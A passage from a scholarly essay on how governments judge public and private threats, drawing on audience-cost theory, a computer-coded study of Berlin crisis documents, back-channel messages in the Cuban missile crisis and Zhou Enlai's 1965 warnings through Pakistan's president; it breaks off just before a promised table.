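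A simple example shows why this should make threats believable. Suppose a leader would lose 10 units by giving way and 15 by going to war. If his rival stands firm, he will back down, so a private threat to fight is a bluff. If he threatens in public and would lose another 6 at home by retreating, he would lose 16 by giving way, so he now prefers to fight. A leader who would lose 25 in a war would still retreat, and would lose the extra 6 for nothing, so he has good reason not to make the threat. A rival who knows this should take a public threat more seriously than a private one.

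Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, the balance of forces and interests that both sides can observe has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat, so democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

The evidence for audience costs is mixed. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, reviews survey experiments in which citizens disapprove of leaders who threaten and then retreat, but also a large body of work that doubts whether this disapproval has much influence on real crises. He also notes that, in theory, a leader who means to fight should make his threat as explicit as he can, since he will not be punished for retreating, yet leaders often hedge. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 American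 citizens judged how firmly countries would stand in a crisis. Both public and private threats made a country look more resolute, though public threats did so slightly more. The participants were ordinary people considering imaginary crises, and they had no other messages to read.

### Reasons to threaten in private

Leaders in Fearon's account worry about their own publics. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both the leader who makes a threat and the leader who receives it answer to a domestic audience. A public threat then makes it harder for the target to yield, because his own citizens will see him give in. A private threat is less credible but easier to obey, and Kurizaki shows that it can be just as effective as a fully credible public one. He illustrates the argument with the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada.

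Trager goes further. In his model, even a private threat can change what the other side believes. His example is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied confidentially, and as delicately as possible, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No public heard the reply, and it was too vague for anyone to show later that Germany had been bluffing. Russia still expected from then on that Germany would support Austria. Trager argues that Russia drew this conclusion because Germany knew the answer would damage their relations and gave it anyway, which a government indifferent to Austria's fate would not have done.

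The same logic can lead a determined state to say nothing. If its threat is convincing, the other side may arm, find allies or strike first. Trager shows that such a state may prefer to catch its rival unprepared, even when a warning would have made the rival back down.

### Counting threats

These theories differ on how a receiver should rank signals. In the simplest version of costly signalling, public threats and military actions should both outweigh private statements. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, predicted that actions would carry the most weight, followed by private statements and then public ones. They tested this on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis.

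Their reasoning starts from how little time officials have. Of 172 meetings of the National Security Council between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin, and only two dealt with nothing else. Officials with so little time notice a halted convoy more readily than another speech. Leaders also make a great many public statements and address several audiences at once. A White House paper of November 1961 noted that Khrushchev had spoken on 7 August about the horrors of nuclear war, which was unusual in a speech to Soviet citizens. An American reader could take that as a threat or as a sign that Khrushchev himself was frightened.

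In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed Khrushchev's suggestion that they write to each other confidentially, because their letters could then be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War.

Katagiri and Min assembled four records covering 1958 to 1963. The document counts below come from their April 2018 manuscript.

| What they wanted to measure | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | *New York Times* reports on Berlin | 91 events |
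| Private statements | Classified State Department telegrams, mostly from Bonn, Moscow and Berlin | 3,977 documents |
| Public statements | Broadcasts and press releases translated by the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service | 10,715 documents |
| American perceptions | White House files on Berlin in the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries | 3,726 documents |

Of the 91 actions, 81 were delays or detentions of military convoys and transports, and seven were nuclear or missile tests. The other three were the building of the Wall, the shooting down of an aircraft and a blockade.

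Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word passages and read about 1,900 of them. They marked whether each Soviet or East German passage showed willingness to use force over Berlin, either by closing the access routes or by fighting. They counted explicit ultimatums as well as hostile hints, such as a private remark in February 1962 that the land and air around Berlin "belong to GDR" (East Germany). In the White House papers, they looked for signs that American officials perceived such willingness. They then used these examples to train a random forest, a computer model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts passages by the words they contain. The model estimated how likely each remaining passage was to express a threat or a perception of one.

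This gave them weekly counts of threats, actions and White House documents expressing worry. Their main statistical model predicts the number of these documents in a given week from that week's signals and the document counts for the previous seven weeks. They included the earlier counts because concern carries over, so a shock in one week can raise the count for some time. They also allowed for American elections, other Soviet-American disputes and the change of president.

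### How much each signal moved the White House

The White House produced an average of about two and a half documents expressing worry each week. The estimates below show how much one extra signal changed that number in the same week and in total, including later weeks. Under "senior officials," Katagiri and Min counted only statements by people such as Khrushchev, Politburo members, the foreign minister and ambassadors.

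| One extra signal | Senior officials: same week | Senior officials: in total | All speakers: same week | All speakers: in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5% | +11.6% | +4.6% | +11.9% |
| Private threat | +2.1% | +5.4% | +0.6% | +1.6% |
| Public threat | +1.1% | +2.8% | −0.2% | −0.6% |

As Katagiri and Min predicted, hostile actions had the largest effect, followed by private threats and then public threats, but all the effects were small. By these figures, it took three or four hostile actions, or seven or eight private threats from senior officials, to produce one additional document expressing worry. The effect of public threats was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

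The table also contains the best evidence in this case that the messenger's standing mattered. A private threat from a senior official had more than three times the effect of an average private threat, perhaps because American officials were more inclined to believe people who could speak for Khrushchev. But senior officials may also have delivered the more serious threats, and an embassy telegram about a talk with the foreign minister was more likely to reach the White House than one about a talk with a border officer.

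The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. For senior officials, the model's coefficient is 0.092 for private threats (standard error 0.034) and 0.048 for public threats (standard error 0.065). The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.044 between them has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap is clearer when the count includes all speakers, at 1.6 to 2.4 standard errors depending on the model's other variables. The data therefore show that private threats had some effect, but it is much less certain that they had more effect than public ones.

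The finding that actions had the largest effect depends partly on which actions are counted. When Katagiri and Min replaced their newspaper list with an older databank of international events, the estimated effect of actions fell sharply. In the model for senior officials, it dropped below that of private threats (0.075 against 0.123). The newspaper list seems preferable because the databank includes milder diplomatic and economic acts, which probably matter less, and omits the detention of two American convoys for 15 hours in October 1963. Still, the ranking is hard to treat as a general law because it changes with the list of events.

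### What the computer read

The computer's mistakes could also have made public statements look less important than they were. In each collection, its labels matched the human coding about four times out of five. On a scale that corrects for matches made by chance, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.49 on the private telegrams and only 0.36 on the public broadcasts. Random errors in measuring a cause usually make its estimated effect look smaller, so some of the noise that Katagiri and Min found in public statements may have come from the computer's labeling errors.

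Sample documents in the paper's appendix show how this could happen. A Moscow broadcast of March 1959 mainly accused the Americans of recklessness, ridiculing their generals for talking about total nuclear war over Berlin, but the model put the chance that it expressed Soviet willingness to use force at 88%. The model gave 73% to an East German statement of July 1958 that condemned the American and British landings in Lebanon and Jordan and had nothing to do with access to Berlin.

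The measure of American perceptions has a similar weakness. In the appendix, the highest-scoring White House passage (94%), from October 1961, lists military steps that the Western allies might take, including a naval blockade and selective nuclear strikes. This is evidence that officials took the danger seriously, but it does not assess Soviet intentions. Hostile acts such as halting a convoy would prompt the same kind of planning. The count of documents expressing worry therefore measures how much attention officials paid to the danger at least as much as what they believed about Soviet intentions.

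Private messages have a further advantage in this count, because an official's write-up of a private conversation for the White House could count as a perception of Soviet resolve even if it changed no reader's mind. Another sample from the White House files, dated 24 August 1961, largely recounts a private conversation in which Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would fight if the West tried to force its way into Berlin, though it would be ridiculous for 200 million people to die over two million Berliners.

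### Whether private messages were really clearer

Katagiri and Min tested their explanation by comparing how widely the computer's scores varied. Among senior officials, the variance was 0.029 for public statements and 0.019 for private ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Private statements were also more threatening on average. Between June and November 1961, the most dangerous months, public statements became more threatening, but their scores did not become more uniform. This counts against the idea that leaders speak clearly in public when it matters most. But the period covers only 22 or 23 weeks, too few to estimate separately how each kind of statement affected the White House.

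It is harder to say that privacy caused the difference. The broadcast service translated a wide range of material, including a report of a delegation from Guinea arriving at an East Berlin airport. The telegrams contain only what American diplomats thought Washington needed to know. Limiting both collections to senior speakers removes much of the trivial material, but the telegrams still reflect the diplomats' selection. Some of the apparent clarity of private speech may therefore come from having a good embassy to report it, which Washington did not have in Beijing in 1950.

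Public statements can also be noisy because several people speak for the same government. In a summary of the research for the Midwest Political Science Association, Min applied this point to President Trump's Twitter threats against North Korea in 2017 and early 2018. Other members of the administration, such as Defense Secretary James Mattis, were taking more measured positions at the time, so Min thought people had exaggerated the danger that the tweets would commit the United States to a war.

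A clear message can be false even when it comes from the person who will make the decision. In September 1962 the West German ambassador in Moscow, Hans Kroll, left a long talk with Khrushchev convinced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany shortly after the American elections in November. Khrushchev had told him that the treaty was fully prepared and would make the Western occupation of Berlin impossible. But the Cuban missile crisis intervened, and Khrushchev never signed such a treaty.

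### How far the finding travels

Most of the private messages in this study came through people with authority to speak for their government. In December 1963, for example, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official that he had instructions to complain about the behaviour of American soldiers at a Berlin checkpoint, and that Moscow did not intend to publish the complaint. Though private, the message bound the Soviet government as much as a formal note would have. The Berlin evidence is therefore of little use in judging whether governments believe an unofficial envoy or a third country's ambassador, such as Panikkar.

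The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship, and Fearon expected audience costs to be weaker in dictatorships, so a finding that Khrushchev's speeches had little effect does not refute him. Kennedy's public threats might have impressed Moscow more than Khrushchev's impressed Washington. Some scholars reply that most autocrats also fear that other members of the elite will punish them if they back down. If they are right, the finding is more damaging to the theory, but a proper test would need Soviet assessments of American threats. Khrushchev's first ultimatum is in any case a poor example of a leader carefully committing himself in public. Vladislav Zubok, a historian whom Katagiri and Min cite, judged that it was mostly improvised.

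The surviving American papers seem unusually complete. Fewer than 1% of the declassified documents have redacted passages, and the files include detailed planning for an American nuclear first strike. But Katagiri and Min left out the few handwritten papers, and their count also misses conversations that officials did not write down, which could include some of the most delicate private messages.

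British records suggest that private diplomacy matters beyond the Berlin crisis. Trager examined what British foreign-policy officials inferred about other states between the Crimean War and the First World War, and found that about half of the inferences recorded in their documents came from diplomatic encounters. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that statements convey no information when the speaker faces no penalty for bluffing, though it does not show that private statements outweighed public ones.

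### Whether Khrushchev's earlier retreat counted against him

Khrushchev had let his first deadline pass, but Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), used American and British records to argue that Washington found his threats more credible in 1961 than in 1958, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. If leaders judged threats by the sender's record, his credibility should have fallen. In Press's view, leaders ask whether an opponent has the power to carry out a threat without unacceptable harm to itself, and whether its interests are large enough to make that worthwhile. They pay little attention to whether it backed down last time.

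Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* that researchers who study crises look for the effects of reputation too late, because a government considers a rival's record when it decides whether to challenge it. By the time a crisis begins, the challenger has already taken that record into account, and leaders talk about the forces and interests immediately in front of them. The pair therefore relied on dispute statistics rather than the minutes of crisis meetings. The statistics cover cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The pair found that states that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges.

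Fearon makes a related argument about power. His *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* describes the conventional wisdom that threats work better for the side with stronger forces or more at stake. His model implies that governments take such visible advantages into account before a crisis starts. If so, Press's approach may have trouble measuring the effect of power during a crisis, for much the same reason that it has trouble measuring the effect of reputation.

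Both sides of this dispute could be right, because Press asks what leaders believe during a crisis, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask which states get into one. Statistics on disputes cannot completely separate a reputation for weakness from weakness itself, because weakness makes a state likely both to back down and to attract new challenges. In Berlin, Soviet power rose while Khrushchev's record got worse, so Press can reasonably conclude that the growth in power outweighed the broken deadline, but he cannot rule out that the broken deadline had some effect. American officials may also not have seen 1959 as a simple retreat, because talks were part of what Khrushchev wanted, and the four powers' foreign ministers met that summer and planned a summit on Berlin.

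## Cuba, 1962: several channels used at once

Katagiri and Min's results for Berlin are averages over more than five years. Over a few days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev heard from each other by letter and radio, and through an ambassador, journalists, intelligence officers and a businessman. They judged each message partly by whether it agreed with the others.

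In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, had turned to Moscow for protection. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. On 22 October President Kennedy revealed them on television and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

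### Kennedy's public warnings

Kennedy had warned Moscow publicly in September. On the 4th he said there was no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba, but "were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise" (*Statement on Cuba*, Teaching American History). On the 13th he went further, saying the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1962). A president speaking in public has full authority and would find it hard to retreat, so by the logic of audience costs Moscow should have believed him.

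But Kennedy was also trying to calm his own public. He said at the same news conference that the shipments so far were no serious threat and that an invasion could not be justified. The Soviet ambassador in Havana, Aleksandr Alekseev, reported in a telegram of 7 September, published alongside Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*, that Kennedy had acknowledged the defensive nature of Cuba's preparations. He added that American press agencies thought the president wanted to quiet those demanding quick action. He mentioned a threat to use "all necessary means" only as a secondary point.

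The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy on 18 October, when the president already knew about the Soviet missiles in Cuba but did not say so. The next day Gromyko told Moscow that an American military adventure against Cuba was "almost inconceivable". He knew that the missiles were being installed, so he either expected Kennedy to accept them or preferred not to send Khrushchev bad news.

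Kennedy's September warning also came late. In his speech on 22 October, he said the size of the operation showed that it had been planned for months. Khrushchev could have heeded the warning only by reversing a decision he was already carrying out.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir that he suggested the first warning, a public statement. He said he did so after the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately assured him that Moscow would put no missiles in Cuba. However, Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings, John F. Kennedy*, show that a State Department team had drafted a statement over the preceding weekend, because Republican senators were accusing the president of hiding a Soviet missile base. Robert Kennedy was not due to see Dobrynin until 2:15 on the afternoon of the 4th. He may have sharpened the wording,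 but the statement was at least partly a reply to critics at home.

### Bolshakov and the false assurances

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer based at the embassy in Washington. According to the journalist Evan Thomas, excerpted in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), he first met Robert Kennedy on a park bench in May 1961, and they met dozens of times over the next 18 months. Bolshakov recalled Kennedy telling him that Khrushchev's circle would surely welcome "truthful firsthand information" from him.

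In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev met Bolshakov and gave him an oral message for the president. According to an editor's note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Bolshakov passed on assurances that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba and cause no trouble before the congressional elections in November, but both assurances were false.

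The Kennedys had reasons to believe the Soviet assurances besides their trust in Bolshakov. Dobrynin had told Robert Kennedy much the same. Khrushchev had sent the promise about the elections through Dobrynin and Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy adviser, and the Soviet news agency TASS had declared that the weapons were purely defensive. But these assurances came from one government, so their agreement showed only that Moscow was repeating the same claims. The official assurances proved no more truthful than those sent through the back channel. Khrushchev was evidently willing to damage his government's credibility, and his own, to install the missiles by surprise.

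Some of the messengers may have been honest. When Robert Kennedy visited Dobrynin on the evening of 23 October, he asked whether the ambassador knew that missiles able to reach most of the United States were in Cuba. Dobrynin avoided the question, and Robert Kennedy concluded that he had not known. A false message is hard to detect when the envoy believes it, because nothing in his manner gives it away. Long acquaintance helps a government judge whether an envoy is honest, but it helps much less in judging whether his superiors have told him the truth.

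Dobrynin reported this conversation in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (Dobrynin, 1962). He had asked why the president had not used their confidential channels before taking such a dangerous step in public. Robert Kennedy replied that there was no point when even the foreign minister was repeating the falsehood. The deception had therefore made it harder for Moscow to receive a private warning. The president probably also wanted to announce the blockade before Khrushchev could prepare a response.

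Robert Kennedy was not entirely candid that night either. He told Dobrynin that he had come on his own initiative. But *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (Kennedy, 1962), his report to his brother, begins by saying that he had made the points "as you suggested", including the claim that he was there without instructions. Moscow therefore received a message from the president presented as a personal visit by his upset brother. The two men also gave different accounts of what Dobrynin had said. Robert Kennedy reported that the ambassador confirmed having given the assurance about missiles, while Dobrynin told Moscow that he had firmly rejected any talk of deception.

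On the same day, two American journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, separately suggested to Bolshakov that the United States might trade its missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, according to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017). They were probably acting on a hint from Robert Kennedy, but the president apparently had not approved the idea. He had said the day before that he would discuss Turkey only after the Soviets agreed to leave Cuba, and Robert did not mention the trade when he reported to him that evening. Bolshakov nevertheless told Moscow that the idea came from "RFK and his circle".

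The Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov once they decided he had misled them. On 5 November the columnist Joseph Alsop described the deception in the *Washington Post*, and the details in his article convinced Dobrynin that Robert Kennedy was behind it. Dobrynin also noted that Robert Kennedy had promised to take Bolshakov to the president to deliver Khrushchev's oral message but never arranged the meeting. The president may therefore have relied on Bolshakov less than the article implied.

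### Khrushchev's talk with William Knox

On 24 October Khrushchev summoned William Knox, the president of Westinghouse's international company, who was in Moscow to discuss trade. Time reported that Knox had not asked for the three-hour interview. Knox had no official standing, but there could be little doubt that his message came from Khrushchev.

Khrushchev told him that if the Americans kept stopping Soviet ships, Soviet submarines would sooner or later sink the American ones. He also said that Cuba held ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads, all under Soviet control, and that he alone could order their use. If the Americans did not believe him, he said, they could attack and find out, and their base at Guantanamo would disappear on the first day. He added that he would be delighted to meet Kennedy. Hilsman reported all this to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Memorandum from Hilsman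 to Rusk, October 26*, without judging whether it was true.

Kydd's point about intermediaries applies to Knox, who could confirm that Khrushchev had made the threat but could not tell whether he meant it. Soviet ships altered course that same day to avoid the blockade, which suggested more caution than the talk of submarines. The statement about warheads was more informative, because one day earlier Dobrynin had refused to confirm that there were any long-range missiles in Cuba.

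### Scali and Feklisov

Aleksandr Feklisov ran the KGB's Washington station under the name Fomin. He had been meeting John Scali, a correspondent for ABC News, for over a year, and Scali had kept the FBI informed. On Friday 26 October they had lunch at the Occidental Restaurant. By Scali's account, Feklisov was haggard and afraid of war, and asked what Scali thought of a settlement in which the Soviets would dismantle the missile bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade.

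Scali hurried to the State Department, where Rusk took the plan as Moscow's first concrete offer. That evening Rusk sent him back to tell Feklisov, on the highest authority, that it had "real possibilities". Feklisov asked repeatedly whether Scali spoke for the White House.

Fursenko and Naftali compared Scali's story with KGB files and found that Feklisov had told Moscow nearly the reverse. According to Feklisov's cable, Scali was the one who was frightened and who wondered aloud whether Castro could offer to remove the missiles in exchange for a guarantee against attack. Feklisov also had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which he would hardly have needed to do if they had chosen Scali as a channel. The files contain no sign that the Soviet government had told Feklisov to propose anything.

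The participants' later recollections do not settle who made the proposal. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Feklisov said it had come from Scali, who vigorously denied it. In his memoirs, Feklisov claimed that neither man discussed a settlement at lunch, but his own cable contradicts this. In his family's account, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Scali again brings the American terms. Fursenko and Naftali suspect two frightened men revived a formula already in circulation. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, had been suggesting something similar since 24 October, and Feklisov mentioned a Cuban proposal at the UN.

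Washington believed Feklisov mainly because a private letter from Khrushchev arrived the same day. The letter was vague. Khrushchev offered to declare that ships bound for Cuba carried no weapons, and said that Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists if the United States promised not to invade, but he did not explicitly offer to remove the missiles. Kennedy's advisers took the letter as evidence that Feklisov spoke for Moscow, and used Feklisov's terms to interpret the letter.

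The match between Feklisov's offer and the letter was weaker evidence that he spoke for Moscow than it looked. Suppose an official thought there was a 50% chance that Feklisov spoke for Moscow, and that an authorised offer would match the letter 90% of the time. If an unauthorised offer would match only 10% of the time, a match should raise the official's estimate to 90%. But if people at the UN were already discussing the formula, an unauthorised offer might match 60% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 60%.

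The mistake did little harm because, according to The American Interest, Khrushchev was preparing to settle on roughly these terms. Kennedy also replied formally to Khrushchev's letter and sent his brother to see Dobrynin, rather than relying on Scali to conclude the agreement. If Khrushchev had wanted something quite different, Washington would have spent a critical day answering an offer that nobody in Moscow had made.

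### Khrushchev's two letters

On the morning of Saturday 27 October, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter from Khrushchev, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers were already discussing his first, private letter, and the new demand looked to them like an ominous hardening of his position. Both letters carried Khrushchev's authority, so the Americans had to decide which one described the terms he would accept.

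The Turkish demand may have come partly from the Americans. According to The American Interest, Bolshakov's report and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann probably played a major part in it. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told the Cubans in November that Soviet leaders had not thought of such a trade until Lippmann raised it. Mikoyan had reason to play down Moscow's interest, since Castro found the idea of a trade repugnant. Khrushchev had also compared the missiles in Turkey with his own when he spoke to Knox on the 24th, a day before Lippmann's column appeared, according to the historian Raymond Garthoff's dating of the column. Khrushchev may therefore have made the comparison on his own but got the idea of a trade from the Americans.

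Khrushchev had made the demand in public, which made it harder for Kennedy to accept. Turkey was an ally, and other NATO members would have seen him give up the missiles there under threat. Kurizaki's argument that secrecy makes it easier to yield closely fits this case. Kennedy's public reply, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962), responded to the terms of the first letter, and he left the question of Turkey to a private conversation.

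Early American accounts concealed that conversation. Within two weeks Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, who had taken the Turkish idea to Bolshakov, published a version based on leaks from the Kennedys. History News Network identifies Alsop and Bartlett as the source of the story that Robert Kennedy resolved the crisis with a "Trollope ploy", ignoring the second letter and accepting the first. The name refers to a character in Anthony Trollope's novels who treats a small gesture as a proposal of marriage.

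### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, 27 October

Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 on October 27 and killed its pilot. At 7:45 that evening Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, the accredited Soviet ambassador, at the Justice Department. Kennedy was the president's brother, he came from a meeting with the president's closest advisers, and this time he spoke openly on the president's behalf. The meeting was secret, but it carried far more authority than anything from Scali or Bolshakov.

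They later disagreed about what Robert Kennedy had said. The National Security Archive has published the main accounts together.

| Account | An American attack | The missiles in Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, written that night | The United States would bomb the bases in the extreme case. The president wanted an answer the next day, as a "request", not an ultimatum | The president would agree to remove them, in four or five months, if Moscow kept it secret |
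| Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969) | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. Moscow had to commit itself by the next day | There could be no bargain, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis |
| Khrushchev's memoirs (1970 and 1974) | The president feared that his army might overthrow him | The president promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange |
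| Memoirs of the advisers McGeorge Bundy (1988) and Dean Rusk (1990) | Rusk denied that there was any danger of a military takeover | The president would remove them, but this was an assurance or a piece of information, not a deal |

Dobrynin's version of the deal on Turkey is the most convincing, because he wrote it within hours and had little reason to invent an American concession. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" about the deal and that he had removed the passage himself. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), dated 30 October, reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed an understanding about the Turkish bases but refused to put it in a written agreement. Without one, the president could keep the promise, as he did, and still deny that he had made it.

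Khrushchev's story of a possible coup probably grew out of a passing remark by Robert Kennedy. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962), Kennedy mentioned that some generals, and not only generals, were "itching for a fight". He said that events might get out of control, but not that the army might seize power.

It is less clear how strongly Robert Kennedy threatened an attack. The American Interest describes the main message as a warning that the United States would make its critical decisions within 12 to 24 hours. Dobrynin's cable is milder. He may have softened the threat for Moscow, or Robert Kennedy may have overstated it in his memoir. On 29 October the president told two military chiefs, in a recorded meeting, that he had decided on Saturday night to begin air strikes the following Tuesday. If so, the warning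 was not a bluff, but the president had a reason to sound firm because he was talking to officers who had wanted to attack.

Dobrynin's interpretation of Robert Kennedy as a messenger changed within four days. On 23 October he took Kennedy's agitation as a sign that the brothers were not fully confident of their decision. On 27 October he told Moscow that he had never seen Kennedy so upset, and that Kennedy had not picked his usual quarrels but kept returning to the shortage of time. Dobrynin now treated Kennedy's distress as evidence of danger, what Jervis would call an index. Years later, Khrushchev still remembered the ambassador's description of an exhausted man.

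Khrushchev probably believed the warning, but it did not cause his decision to give in. According to The American Interest, before Dobrynin's cable arrived he had already seen evidence that the Americans were preparing for war and told the Presidium that he meant to give in. The cable strengthened that decision and made the Presidium hurry. This resembles the Berlin findings, in which military actions had more effect than private warnings.

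Framel (2023) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion in *Assessing Credibility*, a master's thesis on signals in the crisis. Framel finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev both thought private messages were a better guide than public ones to what the other really knew and wanted, though they knew either side might bluff. Neither kind of message consistently outweighed the other. Dobrynin's meeting on the 27th fits this finding well, but Bolshakov's assurances show how harmful the preference for private messages could be.

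### Slow cables and the hotline

Several of these messages took so long to arrive that events overtook them.

| Message | Sent | Received | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's remarks to Knox | Moscow, 24 October | State Department memorandum, 26 October | Two days |
| Khrushchev's private letter | US embassy in Moscow, 26 October, 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington) | White House, 9:15 p.m. | About 11½ hours |
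| Feklisov's report on Friday's meetings with Scali | Washington, about midnight on 26 October | KGB in Moscow, 2:20 p.m. on 27 October, and the Foreign Ministry some five hours later | About 12 hours |

The times in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) show that the State Department passed the telegram containing the letter to the White House more than an hour after Scali had given Feklisov the American reply. Fursenko and Naftali say the letter arrived in the late afternoon, so Rusk may have seen part of it by the time Scali replied.

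Feklisov's report reached the Foreign Ministry after Khrushchev had sent both letters, so it could not have influenced either. Feklisov waited about four hours after his second meeting before sending it, and it then sat for another four hours in the office of the KGB chairman, Vladimir Semichastny. Feklisov later said that he had been waiting for Dobrynin to sign the cable, but Dobrynin denied this. Officials in Moscow did not expect Feklisov to be negotiating, so they did not give his report priority.

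On 28 October Khrushchev avoided these delays by announcing his acceptance over Radio Moscow. Kennedy answered that day without waiting for the official text, as he explained in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962). Dobrynin's instructions to deliver the same answer arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast, and he had to tell Robert Kennedy that the telegraph station had been slow, as he reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (Dobrynin, 1962). Because everyone could hear the radio, Khrushchev could not use it to discuss the secret promise about Turkey.

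The two governments wanted a link as fast as the radio and as private as a cable. On 20 June 1963 they signed an agreement in Geneva to set one up, and it began working on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter connections that carried text, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The main line ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other an exact text to translate and time to consider it. The United States and China did not agree on a similar link between their leaders until 1998.

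A hotline in 1962 would have delivered Khrushchev's private letter most of a day sooner, and Kennedy could have used it to ask whether Feklisov's terms were genuine. It would not have protected him from the false assurances of September, because Khrushchev could have sent those over the hotline too. Kennedy would then have had even less reason to doubt that they came from Khrushchev.

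## Vietnam, 1965: China repeats its warning through several messengers

When the United States went to war in Vietnam, Washington and Beijing had no embassies in each other's capitals and no hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow. So in the spring of 1965 Zhou Enlai, still China's premier, again used intermediaries to tell the Americans what would make China fight. Dean Rusk, who in October 1950 had called a Chinese declaration of war improbable, was now Secretary of State.

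Vietnam was divided at the 17th parallel. In the South, the National Liberation Front (NLF), supported by the communist North, was fighting the American-backed government in Saigon. American aircraft struck the North in August 1964 and were bombing it almost every day by late March 1965. That year the American presence in the South grew from 23,000 advisers to 184,000 combat troops, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* (2015). President Lyndon Johnson could still escalate by invading the North or bombing the bases in China that supported it.

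Hershberg and Chen (2005), in *Informing the Enemy*, treat the messages of 1965 as signalling between the Chinese and US governments. The case can be compared with 1950 because the sender and receiver were nearly the same but the messengers were different.

### Three points for Ayub Khan

On 2 April Zhou met Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, in Karachi. Ayub was due to visit Moscow and then Washington. In the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou gives him three points to convey if the Americans ask what China will do. The points were that China would not start a war with the United States, that it meant what it said and would honour its international obligations, and that it was prepared.

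Zhou offered 1950 as proof of the second point. China had sent a warning through the Indian ambassador, he said, and the Americans had not believed it. Perhaps they would not believe this one either, but "our friend has changed this time, it is not India but Pakistan". China and India had fought a border war in 1962. The Foreign Ministry's fuller notes, the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and the President of Pakistan* (1965), mention general laughter at Zhou's remark about Pakistan. Zhou now said the 1950 warning had concerned American troops crossing the 38th parallel and approaching the Yalu, but the Chinese record of his talk with Panikkar mentions only the parallel.

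Zhou's first point was a reassurance, and threats don't work without one. If Washington had expected China to attack anyway, it would have gained nothing by holding back.

Zhou also thought about which messengers would impress Americans. He told Ayub that two marshals had already warned against a war with China, and that Ayub would be the third. One was Britain's Field Marshal Montgomery, who had visited China twice. The other was the late Douglas MacArthur, who according to Zhou had given the same advice to Eisenhower and Kennedy.

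Zhou threatened a war without limits later in the conversation, separately from his three points. If the Americans bombed China on a large scale, he said, that would be war, and war had no boundaries. The Chinese text published in 1990, available as the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), also places the remark outside the three points. On 16 May, Zhou included it as a fourth point when he told two representatives of the NLF about his message, as recorded in the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965). The table compares these two versions with an American summary of what the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told a British diplomat on 31 May.

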